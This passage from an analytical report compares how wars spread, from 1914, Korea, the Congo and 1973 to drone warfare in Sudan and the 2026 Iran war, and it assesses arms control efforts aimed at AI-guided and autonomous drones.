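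The delay may have made the war larger. Most foreign diplomats accepted that Austria-Hungary was entitled to some retaliation. Otte believes the great powers would not have intervened if Austria-Hungary had quickly occupied Belgrade and then made limited demands. William Mulligan also thinks a fast and very limited strike might have kept the war local. But Austria-Hungary's army would not be ready to attack until 12 August, according to MIT, and its leaders wanted to crush Serbia rather than punish it. They declared war two weeks before the army was ready because, according to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, they wanted to present Europe with an accomplished fact before anyone could mediate.

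### Trains and timetables

A country mobilised by calling up its reservists and sending them to the border by train. General staffs had spent years perfecting the timetables. The National Archives explains that they believed whichever country finished mobilising first could strike first and perhaps win.

Mobilisation timetables gave leaders deadlines that had little to do with diplomacy. Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had one plan for fighting Serbia alone and another for fighting Russia too. He had to know which war it would be by the fifth day of mobilisation, because redirecting the trains after that would cause delays. Russian generals warned that mobilising only against Austria-Hungary would make it harder to mobilise against Germany later. False reports that Germany had already begun mobilising added to the pressure.

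Germany's war plan did the most to widen the war in 1914. It required Germany to attack France through Belgium before its main campaign against Russia, so a quarrel in the Balkans led to an invasion in western Europe. The invasion of Belgium then gave a divided British government a reason to fight.

This hurry made sense only if attackers had the advantage, as leaders of the time wrongly believed. Their false belief about weapons was probably more dangerous than the weapons themselves. Van Evera (1984) argues that rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders.

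### Did leaders slide into war or choose it?

The British wartime leader David Lloyd George later said that the nations had slithered over the brink into war in 1914. The historian A. J. P. Taylor described a more mechanical process, which he called "war by timetable". If they were right, 1914 is a frightening precedent for weapons that respond faster than people can.

The most disputed evidence concerns 30 July 1914. Early that morning, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, urged Austria-Hungary to stop in Belgrade and negotiate. At two in the afternoon, the German chief of staff, Moltke, urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise at once. According to MIT, Moltke may have wanted peace but feared falling behind the Russian, French and Belgian armies, or he may have wanted a war with Russia before it grew stronger and welcomed the excuse.

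The timing supports the darker explanation but doesn't prove it. The German government learned of Russia's preparations on 27 July, but Bethmann kept supporting Austria-Hungary for two more days. He changed course only around the time he heard that Britain would probably fight. Late on 30 July, before it knew about Russia's full mobilisation, his government agreed to decide at noon the next day whether to mobilise. Germany might therefore have mobilised on 31 July even if the Tsar had waited.

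In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg gives more weight to how German leaders reacted to Russia. Yet he also doubts that military machinery overwhelmed diplomacy, because governments on the continent had barely discussed the possible terms of a settlement. Only the risk of war made them consider compromise, so they could hardly finish negotiating before they took that risk. Dale Copeland replies that Germany preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia. If so, the exact order of the mobilisations would matter much less.

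Otte thinks German leaders had no real plan and calls them "criminally stupid". 1914-1918-online places more responsibility on choices made in Vienna and Berlin, where leaders wanted a local war and knowingly risked a European one. That account is the most convincing. Once leaders had taken the risk, the timetables made it much harder for them to change their minds in the last week.

### Why the war spread in 1914 but not in 1912

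The politics changed a good deal in the nineteen months between the two crises, but the weapons hardly did, so weapons can't explain the different outcomes.

In 1912 Britain warned Germany before Austria-Hungary had attacked anyone. In 1914 British ministers did not know what they would do, and their clearest warning arrived the day after Austria-Hungary declared war. By then Franz Ferdinand, who had opposed war with Serbia, was dead, and Germany had freely offered Austria-Hungary the support it withdrew in 1912.

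The earlier crisis had made the next one harder to contain. After its defeat, Bulgaria turned away from Russia, which left Serbia as Russia's only ally in the Balkans. Hall argues that Russia could not abandon Serbia without losing the region. Germany and Russia had both begun to enlarge their armies. Russia's programme would add 40% to its army by 1917, and German leaders expected that by then they could no longer win a war on two fronts. The Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, Berchtold, had lost faith in great-power conferences and started using ultimatums in 1913, according to the history website Century Ireland.

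This fits Senese and Vasquez's argument that repeated crises become harder to settle, even though the earlier one had ended without a great-power war.

### Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 with Soviet weapons. Ethnic Koreans who had served in China's army made up almost half of the invasion force. The United States sent aircraft and ships within days and ground troops soon after, because its leaders feared that a communist victory would encourage attacks elsewhere. They also sent a fleet to the Taiwan Strait, which persuaded Chinese leaders that the war was partly about them.

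By September the North had almost won. An American landing at Inchon, far behind the front, then broke its army, and the US government had to decide whether to stop at the old border, the 38th parallel, or unite Korea by force. Early on 3 October, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told India's ambassador that China would fight if American troops crossed the parallel. American officials distrusted the ambassador and thought Zhou was probably bluffing. American troops crossed in strength a few days later.

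Chinese soldiers secretly crossed the Yalu River, Korea's border with China, on 19 October. They marched at night and hid by day, so American reconnaissance aircraft missed most of them. The Americans got stronger evidence in late October and early November, when Chinese troops defeated American and South Korean units around Unsan, and those units captured some Chinese soldiers. The Chinese then broke off their attacks.

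General MacArthur, the commander of the United Nations forces, had more than two weeks to reconsider, but he took China's pause for weakness and ordered another advance towards the Yalu on 24 November. China attacked in force the next day and drove his army back out of North Korea.

Historians disagree about whether China would have stayed out of the Korean War if American forces had stopped earlier. An American army on the Yalu River was an obvious threat to Chinese industry in Manchuria. But China had begun gathering troops near the border in July, and Mao also cared about his revolution's standing and his obligations to North Korea. Stopping well short of the river would have given him less reason to fight, but he might still have fought.

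China and the United States fought each other for almost three years but still kept the war in Korea. China called its soldiers volunteers, and it never attacked American bases in Japan. American pilots had orders to bomb only the Korean end of the Yalu bridges. President Truman refused to use Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan, and he dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 after the general publicly pressed for a wider war.

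### The Second Congo War, 1998–2003

The war in Congo drew in at least seven other African states, but no great powers fought each other. It grew out of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, after which many of the killers fled into Congo and began raiding Rwanda from there. Rwanda and Uganda helped the rebel leader Laurent-Désiré Kabila take power in Congo in 1997. A year later he ordered their troops to leave.

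On 2 August 1998, soldiers in eastern Congo mutinied with Rwandan support. Two days later, Rwandan troops flew in commandeered airliners to Kitona, an air base on the other side of the country. They recruited Congolese soldiers there and advanced on the capital, Kinshasa, hoping to replace Kabila before anyone could help him.

They nearly succeeded, but their rapid advance gave Kabila's allies a reason to act at once. Angola's government was fighting rebels who used Congo as a base, and it feared that a new government in Kinshasa would help them. Its army attacked the Rwandans from behind on 22 August, while Zimbabwean troops defended the capital. Namibia and later Chad also sent forces to help Kabila. Uganda and Burundi joined Rwanda's side in the east, where they had their own rebels to fight.

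Several governments tried to stop the war early. The United States told Congo's neighbours on 5 August not to get involved, and regional leaders held a summit that failed to produce a truce. Rwanda denied for months that its troops were in Congo, which probably made an agreement harder because nobody could negotiate their withdrawal until Rwanda admitted they were there.

Forces in the Second Congo War relied on rifles, mortars and chartered aircraft. Foreign armies and local militias paid for part of the war by selling diamonds, gold and other minerals, so they had a reason to stay even when they weren't winning. Alliances were much looser than in Europe. Rwanda and Uganda began the war together and later fought each other in the city of Kisangani. By one widely cited estimate, the war and its aftermath had killed 5.4 million people by 2007, mostly through disease and hunger, although critics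 think this figure is far too high.

Great powers stayed out of the war in Congo because none had promised to defend the country, had a large force there, or had a rival there it badly wanted to stop. Cheap weapons and porous borders helped cause a terrible regional war, but they didn't give great powers any of these reasons to join.

### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to recover land they had lost six years earlier. Neither superpower had planned the war, but each had a client it did not want defeated.

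In the first days of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Soviet-supplied missiles destroyed many Israeli tanks and aircraft, and both sides used up weapons much faster than they had expected. The Soviet Union began flying supplies to Egypt and Syria. The United States started its airlift to Israel on 14 October and delivered about 22,000 tons in a month. Israel was already winning in Syria when the American airlift began, and its troops soon crossed the Suez Canal.

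The superpowers agreed on a ceasefire, and the UN Security Council called for it on 22 October. But fighting continued, and Israeli troops surrounded Egypt's Third Army. On 24 October, President Sadat of Egypt asked both superpowers to send soldiers to enforce the ceasefire. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that they go together and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise have to consider acting alone. Soviet airborne divisions were already on alert.

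Within a few hours, American officials raised the alert level of their forces worldwide, including nuclear forces. The American and Soviet navies had about 150 ships close together in the Mediterranean, so a mistake could have been very dangerous. But the crisis eased the next day. Sadat asked instead for a UN force without superpower troops, and Brezhnev did not answer the alert with one of his own. American officials pressed Israel hard to spare the Third Army and let supplies through.

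The alert may not be why Brezhnev sent no troops. Soviet officials later said that their leaders had never intended to send any. If so, the Americans were deterring something that was unlikely to happen. Pressure on Israel probably mattered more, because it removed the reason for intervention. The superpowers had signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war four months earlier, but Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, later called it only "marginally useful".

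### When outsiders joined

| War | Who joined after the fighting began | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Second Balkan War, 1913 | Romania, after about 11 days, and then the Ottoman Empire | To take land from Bulgaria |
| First World War, 1914 | Germany and Russia, after 4 days | To protect an ally and avoid a weaker position later |
| Korea, 1950 | The United States, after 2 days; China, after 116 | To prevent a partner's defeat and keep a rival away |
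| Congo, 1998 | Zimbabwe and Angola, within three weeks | To save Kabila and, for Angola, to deny rebels a base |
| October 1973 | No superpower, though the American alert came after 18 days | The Soviet Union wanted to prevent Egypt's defeat |

Outside powers usually joined a war because a side they supported was losing. The danger was therefore often greatest when the other side was succeeding, as in the advance to the Yalu in Korea, the march on Kinshasa and the encirclement of Egypt's Third Army. Weapons that let one side win quickly could make such moments more common, while weapons that produce a stalemate could make them rarer, even if they kill more people.

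The Balkan Wars are the main exception. The Ottoman Empire lost almost all its European territory in 1912, and no great power came to its aid. The states that joined the fighting in 1913 attacked the side that was losing that year. Outside governments rescue a losing state only if they think it is worth the risk, and some can take advantage of its weakness instead.

More time did not reliably produce a better outcome. The governments of 1914 had weeks to prevent a war, and MacArthur had a clear warning from the battlefield before his final advance. American officials had only hours to answer Brezhnev in 1973, but it helped most that both superpowers wanted the war to end and had influence over the governments fighting it. The German government had similar influence over Austria-Hungary in 1914, but spent most of the crisis using it to push its ally toward war.

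### What AI tools could have changed

Software that searches satellite images could have shown the Tsar's generals in 1914 that Germany had not yet mobilised, or found some of the Chinese troops hiding in Korea in 1950. But drones in a warehouse are harder to see than trains full of reservists. French generals before 1914 feared that Germany could mobilise secretly for a week, and a government facing thousands of hidden drones might have better reason for the same fear.

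With AI-guided weapons, Austria-Hungary could also have struck Belgrade within a day of the assassination, while it still had much of Europe's sympathy. If Otte and Mulligan are right, striking that quickly might have kept the war small. In the Congo, by contrast, Rwanda's fast attack brought in Angola. But Rwanda was trying to replace a government, whereas Otte and Mulligan have a limited punishment in mind. A fast attack is more likely to keep a war local when the attacker has a limited aim and stops after achieving it. Any long-range drone that was ready to launch would provide most of this benefit, even without AI.

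Cheap weapons could weaken the kind of influence that ended the 1973 crisis. Israel needed American aircraft and ammunition, so American officials could make demands. A client that builds its own drones and downloads the software to guide them can ignore its patron for longer. The patron might find it easier to stay out, but it would be less able to stop a war that was drawing in its rival.

Most of the fighting and deaths in the Congo war occurred in the Congo itself, while distance kept Harare and Kampala fairly safe. Militias with long-range drones could have attacked the capitals of the countries that intervened against them. Such attacks might have led some of those governments to withdraw sooner and others to send more troops. Even so, the United States and Russia would have had little reason to fight each other over the Congo.

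AI would have made much less difference to what leaders wanted. Austria-Hungary's ministers had discussed the risk of Russian intervention on 7 July and still wanted to crush Serbia, so more accurate intelligence about Russia would not have changed their aim. Fabricated messages could make a real warning harder to recognise, but in 1950 the Americans knew that the warning came from Zhou and wrongly concluded that he did not mean it.

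## How far AI weapons and tools have spread across borders

Dozens of governments and about ninety armed groups have attack drones. So far, most of these drones are cheap, and only a small share use AI to find or follow a target.

Turkey, China, the United States, Israel and Iran are the main suppliers of armed drones. The Turkish company Baykar says it has sold its TB2 to more than 30 countries. The TB2 is a propeller drone that carries small guided bombs and costs roughly $5 million. China has sold similar drones across the Middle East and Africa, often to governments that the United States had turned down. Iran mostly supplies its partners, including Russia, the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

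The 2024 Global Peace Index counted 91 non-state groups that used drones in attacks in 2023, up from six in 2018. Most fly converted hobby drones with a range of a few kilometres. The Houthis can hit cities more than a thousand kilometres away, but very few other groups can.

Russia and Ukraine make far more drones than anyone else at war. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. These are small aircraft that a pilot flies into a target while watching through the drone's camera. President Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in 2025 that Russia was building about 2,700 Gerans a month, which are long-range drones based on Iran's Shahed. Iran publishes little about its own drone production. Its news agencies reported a delivery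 of 1,000 drones to the army in January 2025, but the 2026 war has probably made older estimates of its output useless.

These figures are a purchasing plan, a president's boast and an enemy's estimate, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

### What it costs to stop a drone

| Weapon | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian first-person-view drone | $600 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000–5,000 |
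| Geran-2 or Shahed-136 long-range drone | $20,000–70,000 |
| American guided rocket fired from a jet | $25,000–40,000 |
| American short-range air-to-air missile | $450,000 |
| Patriot missile (PAC-3 MSE) | $4 million |

Suppose a country faces 100 long-range drones that cost $50,000 each, for a total of $5 million. If it fires two Patriot missiles at each drone, it spends $800 million. If it instead uses $3,000 interceptor drones and needs three to destroy each attacking drone (an invented figure), it spends $900,000, which is less than the attacker spent.

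A defender can run out of missiles before it runs out of money. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 Patriot missiles in 2025, and Russia launched 810 drones at Ukraine in one night that September. Ukraine therefore tries to save its Patriots for ballistic missiles and stops most drones with guns, jamming and cheaper interceptors.

A government that can't afford to keep shooting drones down has a strong reason to attack the place they come from. If that place is an airfield or a workshop in a third country, the attack spreads the war. A government with plenty of cheap interceptors has less reason to launch such an attack.

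### What AI adds to a cheap drone

A first-person-view drone often loses its radio link in the last few hundred metres, when it flies low behind trees or comes close to the enemy's jammers. Machine guidance lets it keep steering towards its target without the link. The pilot still chooses the target, marking a vehicle on the screen while the picture is good. Software then recognises the vehicle in each new image and steers the drone towards it.

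Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need almost seven drones per hit without guidance and between one and two with it. The real gain must depend a good deal on pilots, weather and jamming.

Even so, very few drones had AI. Bondar found that Ukraine bought nearly two million drones in 2024, and only about 10,000 of them, or 0.5%, had it. In 2025 the company Auterion agreed to supply another 33,000 guidance kits under an American contract worth about $50 million, enough to equip fewer than 1% of the drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. Each kit cost about $1,500, more than twice as much as a simple drone, but on Bondar's figures it would cut the cost of a hit from $4,000 to about $2,800. Ukraine has other suppliers too, and the share of its drones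 with AI has probably grown since.

Armies also counter jamming without AI. Many Russian and Ukrainian drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, so they have no radio link to jam and the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact.

Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself, using a small commercial computer made by Nvidia. But Russia has also given people more control over some Geran drones than they had over the basic version, by adding cameras and radio links that let them steer the drones.

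### Weapons that choose their own targets

Weapons that attack radars autonomously, such as the Israeli Harpy, have existed for decades. It is harder to establish whether a weapon has picked out people or vehicles by itself.

In the most famous case, a UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in Libya had retreated the year before under attack from drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or show that one had been operating autonomously, but newspapers reported this as the first time a machine had decided to kill someone. The manufacturer said that a person has to choose the Kargu-2's target.

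In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. The claim is more direct than the UN panel's, but Saker sells the drones and so has a commercial interest in making it.

Wreckage can show that a drone had the hardware for autonomous attack, but it rarely shows which mode the drone was in when it struck. Most public evidence therefore comes from manufacturers or from enemies who have taken captured drones apart. Governments trying to work out why a drone hit their soldiers would face the same difficulty and have much less time.

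### How the weapons travel

Iran has given the Houthis designs, parts and training as well as finished drones, so the group can assemble many weapons itself. Ukraine has armed foreign rebels too. David Ignatius reported in *The Washington Post* in December 2024 that Ukrainian intelligence had sent about 20 drone operators and 150 small drones to the Syrian rebels who were about to overthrow Bashar al-Assad.

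Weapon parts move through ordinary trade. When Ukrainian investigators removed 52 components from an Iranian Shahed drone, 40 appeared to come from American companies. A distributor in one country can sell such parts to a trading firm in another without knowing where they will end up. Published object-recognition models and AI tools for breaking into computers can be sent across borders online.

Skilled people may be the most important export. A group that buys a large drone may still be unable to maintain it, plan its route or interpret its footage. Hiring operators solves that problem quickly, and the best-documented example is in Sudan.

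### Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed militias, since April 2023. *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* (Zaidan, 2026) describes how both sides began with small drones in Khartoum, where the army armed civilian models with Ukrainian help. The army retook the capital in March 2025, and the RSF soon turned to long-range attacks. That May, the RSF struck Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital on the Red Sea. The city lost all its power, and humanitarian flights stopped.

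The type of drone that reached Port Sudan is still in dispute. Yale researchers had identified six Chinese-made drones at Nyala, the RSF's main air base in Darfur. Zaidan says these had a range of 250 kilometres, enough to reach Port Sudan, but Nyala is about 1,500 kilometres away. The RSF must have used another type or launched from much closer, unless 250 kilometres is only how far the drone can fly before losing its radio link.

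In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported grounds to believe that a network of people and organisations in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Chad, Libya and Somalia had supplied the RSF with weapons, training and foreign personnel (Le Poidevin, *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes*, 2026). Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026) reports that cargo aircraft stopped at Bosaso in northern Somalia and at several Libyan bases, then flew on through Chad or directly to Nyala. It also reports that Chinese-made howitzers and air-defence systems in RSF areas matched equipment the UAE had previously imported.

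The network also supplied up to 2,000 Colombian contractors, who operated and maintained drones, artillery and air defences. Witnesses said some had trained for two months at a military-style facility in the UAE. The mission's chair, Mohamed Chande Othman, told the Human Rights Council that former Colombian soldiers had played an "integral role" in RSF drone operations (UNOG Newsroom, *HRC63*, 2026).

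The UAE denies all this, saying it has supplied no arms and has complied with sanctions (Ata, 2026, *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*). Chad called the allegations against it false. Somalia said it had not allowed military use of its territory, but admitted to "gaps" in how its federal and regional governments share information. The UN mission named "individuals and entities" in the UAE rather than the state. Human Rights Watch went further and said the company that appears to have hired the Colombians was licensed to work for the Emirati government and linked to the ruling family.

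Much less is public about the Sudanese army's suppliers, because the UN mission has only begun to investigate them. Where the army had carried out strikes, the mission found wreckage consistent with the Akinci, a large Turkish armed drone. The conflict-monitoring group ACLED named Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt as sources of the army's drone technology, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026).

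### The deaths in Sudan, and the neighbours

allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports these civilian deaths, which the UN Human Rights Office has confirmed, and warns that the true numbers are probably higher.

| 2026 | Civilians killed | Killed by drones | Drones' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 1,390 | about 1,110 | 80% |
| July to October | 840 | about 520 | 62% |
| Total | 2,230 | about 1,630 | 73% |

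The drone deaths came in bursts, with the office documenting at least 306 in the first three weeks of October, according to allAfrica. In the first half of the year it recorded at least 39 drone strikes on markets, 17 on fuel tankers and depots, and 16 on health facilities. An army strike on a teaching hospital in East Darfur in March killed 70 people. The previous December, RSF drones hit a kindergarten in Kalogi, then both the people who came to help and a hospital, killing 114 people, about 60 of them children.

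The attacks have become more frequent and much deadlier. Think Global Health reports that ACLED counted 277 drone strikes in 2024 and 472 in 2025, a rise of 70%. Over the same period, deaths from drone strikes, including those of fighters, rose by 600% to at least 2,670. If both counts are roughly right, the average strike killed about four times as many people in 2025 as in 2024. Larger drones, better crews and a greater willingness to hit crowds could all have contributed.

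The drones' range also put people far from the front in danger. The UN office attributed to the RSF 29 drone strikes on power and fuel sites in 11 states between 20 October and 4 November 2026. The strikes caused blackouts and fuel shortages for millions of people. GZERO Media describes the war after the recapture of Khartoum as a stalemate in which drones let each side hurt the other at little risk to itself.

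Some of the violence has crossed Sudan's borders or come close. The UN Security Council condemned the October 2026 drone strikes on Abyei, which both Sudan and South Sudan claim. In December 2025, Chad's army said a drone from Sudan had killed two of its soldiers in the border town of Tiné. Neighbouring countries were already involved through the supply routes, and UN investigators identified fighters from South Sudan, Chad and Ethiopia.

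Yet none of this has turned Sudan's war into an open war between states. Turkish drones and Chinese air defences have destroyed each other there without causing a crisis between Turkey and China, partly because China does not seem to have armed the RSF directly. Iran, which ACLED lists as a supplier to the army, attacked the Gulf states in 2026, but because of its war with the United States and Israel. According to ACLED, the Iran war has affected the one in Sudan by complicating both Sudanese sides' relations with their regional allies.

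Little of the evidence from Sudan is about AI. The UN investigators stressed the drones' longer range and flight times, foreign crews and steady supply. Remotely piloted drones and drones that fly to fixed coordinates could have done most of the killing they describe.

### What weaker forces still lack

The RSF's reliance on the 2,000 Colombians shows weakness as well as strength. The group had money and a supply of advanced weapons, but it still needed foreigners to operate them. Foreign crews are expensive to replace, and they can reveal a patron's role.

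Scale is another limit. The 29 strikes on Sudan's power and fuel sites took just over two weeks, and Russia launched 28 times as many drones in one night. A force that can send only a few drones at a time has to choose its targets well, which takes good intelligence. Transformers and fuel depots are easy to find because they don't move and they appear on commercial satellite pictures. It is much harder to find an aircraft before it takes off or a commander who changes houses every night, and most armed groups have no satellites or reconnaissance aircraft.

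Drones help some armies more than others. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull compare Mali, Chad and Sudan by who had drones and countermeasures, how the parties fought and how much cover the terrain offered. In Chad, only one side had good access to drones, and the fighting took place in open country, where vehicles are easy to see. In Sudan, both sides have competed to obtain drones and defences against them. Mali's government has Turkish drones, but in late 2025 jihadists on motorbikes still cut off much of the capital's fuel by attacking tanker convoys.

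Defences can also improve within months. By September 2025 the defence publisher *Janes* had verified three crashes of Akinci drones in Sudan and found signs that the RSF had a Chinese air-defence system, the FK-2000. Zaidan reports that the army then obtained better Turkish air defences, and that in February 2026 one of its Akincis destroyed an FK-2000. Leads of well under a year make it hard for either side to win quickly with a new drone, but they also keep both sides dependent on foreign suppliers, who are drawn further into the war with each round of upgrades.

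### Attempts to restrict the supply

Export controls have slowed the trade in parts but not stopped it. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted sales to Russia of chips and other goods useful in weapons. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia's imports of the most important of these goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below their earlier level. Traders had rerouted them through third countries, often at higher prices. Controls on the most powerful AI chips do even less to restrict drones, because Simmons-Edler and colleagues showed that the computers on board fall far below the limits.

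Finished weapons are easier to trace than common parts. UN investigators could match the howitzers in Darfur to earlier Chinese exports because few countries had bought that model, but this method would not work for a motor that thousands of hobbyists own.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which 35 governments have joined since 1987, mainly aims to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Under its strictest rule, members normally refuse to export a missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, a payload limit that made sense when a dangerous long-range weapon had to be big. The rule doesn't cover Iran's Shahed drone, which flies much further but carries a far smaller warhead, and Iran isn't a member. Turkey's TB2 drone is also too small. Its Akinci can carry more than a tonne, but Turkey exports it widely despite being a member. The United States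 long followed the rule strictly and lost customers to China, then loosened its interpretation in 2020 and again in 2025.

An arms embargo on Sudan could cover drones of every size. The existing one applies only to Darfur, and the UN mission's findings show that governments have enforced it badly. In May 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for measures to keep increasingly advanced armed drones from both sides (UN Geneva, 2026). The United States proposed extending the embargo to the whole country and restricting drones and dual-use technology. It withdrew the plan in October after Russia opposed it and several other members of the Security Council preferred a simple renewal (Boechat, 2026, *UN extends Sudan sanctions to December*). China also wanted to confine the sanctions to Darfur (Massoud, 2026, *UN Security Council extends arms embargo in Sudan's Darfur*). The Council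 extended the existing measures until 11 December 2026.

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. By the time of its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text changed on the conference's last night. At about two in the morning, it still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

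A UN arms conference gave government experts a mandate to draft a text on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement (ICRC, 2026). The Red Cross has the better case, because Russia or the United States can still veto a binding text in 2028, and armies will by then have had two more years to get used to the weapons.

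Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to verify, because a software update can remove a drone's need for a pilot's approval. Even a strict ban on autonomous weapons would allow an army or a militia to buy thousands of remotely piloted drones, hire foreign crews and send them across a border.

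## What happened when drones crossed borders in 2025 and 2026

Drones crossed many borders in 2025 and 2026, and most of the countries they entered did not go to war in response. The table compares the main cases. NATO's eastern edge has two columns because Russia launched the drones that entered Poland, while Ukraine launched those that strayed over Finland and the Baltic states, with which it has friendly relations.

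| | Iran war, from February 2026 | Poland, September 2025 | Finland and the Baltic states, 2026 | India and Pakistan, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who launched the drones | Mainly Iran and its allies | Russia | Ukraine | Both sides |
| Was the crossing intended? | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Deaths | Thousands, from all weapons | None | None | Roughly 70–80, few of them from drones |
| Outside commitments | American bases in the Gulf; a Saudi-Pakistani defence pact | NATO treaty | NATO treaty | None that obliged anyone to fight |
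| Who joined | Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait, Bahrain, Hezbollah, the Houthis | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| What limited the fighting | Truces, missile shortages, Russian and Chinese caution | Doubt about intent, and a way to respond without force | No hostile intent | American pressure and fear of nuclear war |

### From Gaza to Tehran

The Iran war grew partly out of a local one. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in Israel, and Israel invaded Gaza. Within weeks the Houthis began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles, saying they were acting for the Palestinians. The United States and Britain started bombing the Houthis in January 2024.

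The Houthis, an armed group about 2,000 kilometres from Gaza, had joined the war there, and two nuclear powers had responded. That fits the argument that cheap weapons widen wars. But neither power attacked Iran for arming the Houthis. Later that month, an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan with a drone. The United States responded by bombing more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, some belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but nothing inside Iran.

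Israel and Iran started to attack each other directly in April 2024, when Israel bombed the Iranian consulate in Damascus and Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites, starting a twelve-day war that the United States joined by bombing three nuclear sites. Iran sent about 1,000 drones towards Israel during the war, but nearly all of them failed to arrive, so its ballistic missiles did almost all the damage in Israel.

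On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, during talks about its nuclear programme. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The United States had spent weeks assembling its largest force in the region since 2003, and President Trump had approved the operation the day before the attack.

Trump had time to think before he chose to attack. No stray drone had forced the United States into this war, and no American ally was about to collapse. He did give Iran's support for armed groups as one of his reasons, and drones had made some of those groups more dangerous. Still, any argument that AI or drones cause wider wars has to depend mainly on what happened after the attack.

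### How the war reached the Gulf

Iran hit back at Israel and at American bases across the region within hours. By the end of the second day it had attacked Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Jordan, Oman and Iraq. Its government said it was aiming at American forces and would treat any country that let the attackers use its territory as a legitimate target. Saudi Arabia had closed its airspace to the attackers but came under fire anyway. Iranian weapons also fell on airports, hotels, refineries and homes.

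The five Gulf states below reported these attacks in the first weeks. Kuwait's figures run to 10 March and the others to 18 March.

| Country | Missiles | Drones | Drones' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 342 | 1,699 | 83% |
| Kuwait | 237 | 445 | 65% |
| Saudi Arabia | 38 | 435 | 92% |
| Bahrain | 132 | 234 | 64% |
| Qatar | 203 | 87 | 30% |
| Total | 952 | 2,900 | 75% |

Jordan reported another 204 missiles and drones. By 10 April, Turkey's Anadolu news agency had counted 6,413 missiles and drones fired at seven Arab countries in 41 days.

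Iran could have reached all of these countries with missiles alone. In 1991, Iraq fired fewer than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel and the Gulf states in about six weeks. Drones let Iran attack on a much larger scale. The drones were also more effective against these countries than against Israel, probably because they had a much shorter distance to fly and the defenders had less time to find them. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait.

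The drones also used up many of the defenders' missiles. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, estimated that by 29 March the UAE and Kuwait had fired about 75% of their Patriot missiles and Bahrain as much as 87%. Running low on missiles gave their governments more reason to attack the launch sites.

However, the drones did not obviously help Iran keep up its attacks for longer. One analyst estimated that in about the first ten days, Iran's missile launches fell from 480 a day to 40 and its drone launches from 720 to 60, a 92% drop in both cases.

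### How the Gulf states came to strike back

The Gulf governments had not asked for the war, and at first they pressed for diplomacy. On 1 March the Saudi crown prince threatened to respond to further attacks with force, but his government and the others remained cautious because they feared making things worse.

On 7 March, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, apologised to neighbouring countries for the attacks and blamed miscommunication in the ranks. He promised not to attack them again unless the United States attacked Iran from their territory, but the attacks continued. Iran's forces were following a decentralised plan designed to survive the loss of their leaders, and Pezeshkian had little control over the Revolutionary Guards.

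The president of Iran said publicly that he wanted to spare these countries, but it made no difference. This suggests that leaders may not be able to contain a war even when they see it spreading. People caused this failure rather than software, but a force whose weapons choose when to fire could be at least as hard to call off.

After a little more than two weeks, Gulf governments began urging the United States to keep fighting until it had seriously weakened Iran. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain all eventually attacked Iran themselves and fought its allied militias in Iraq. Some of this was secret. The UAE bombed an oil refinery on Iran's Lavan Island just after the first ceasefire in April, but didn't claim responsibility, and its role emerged only later.

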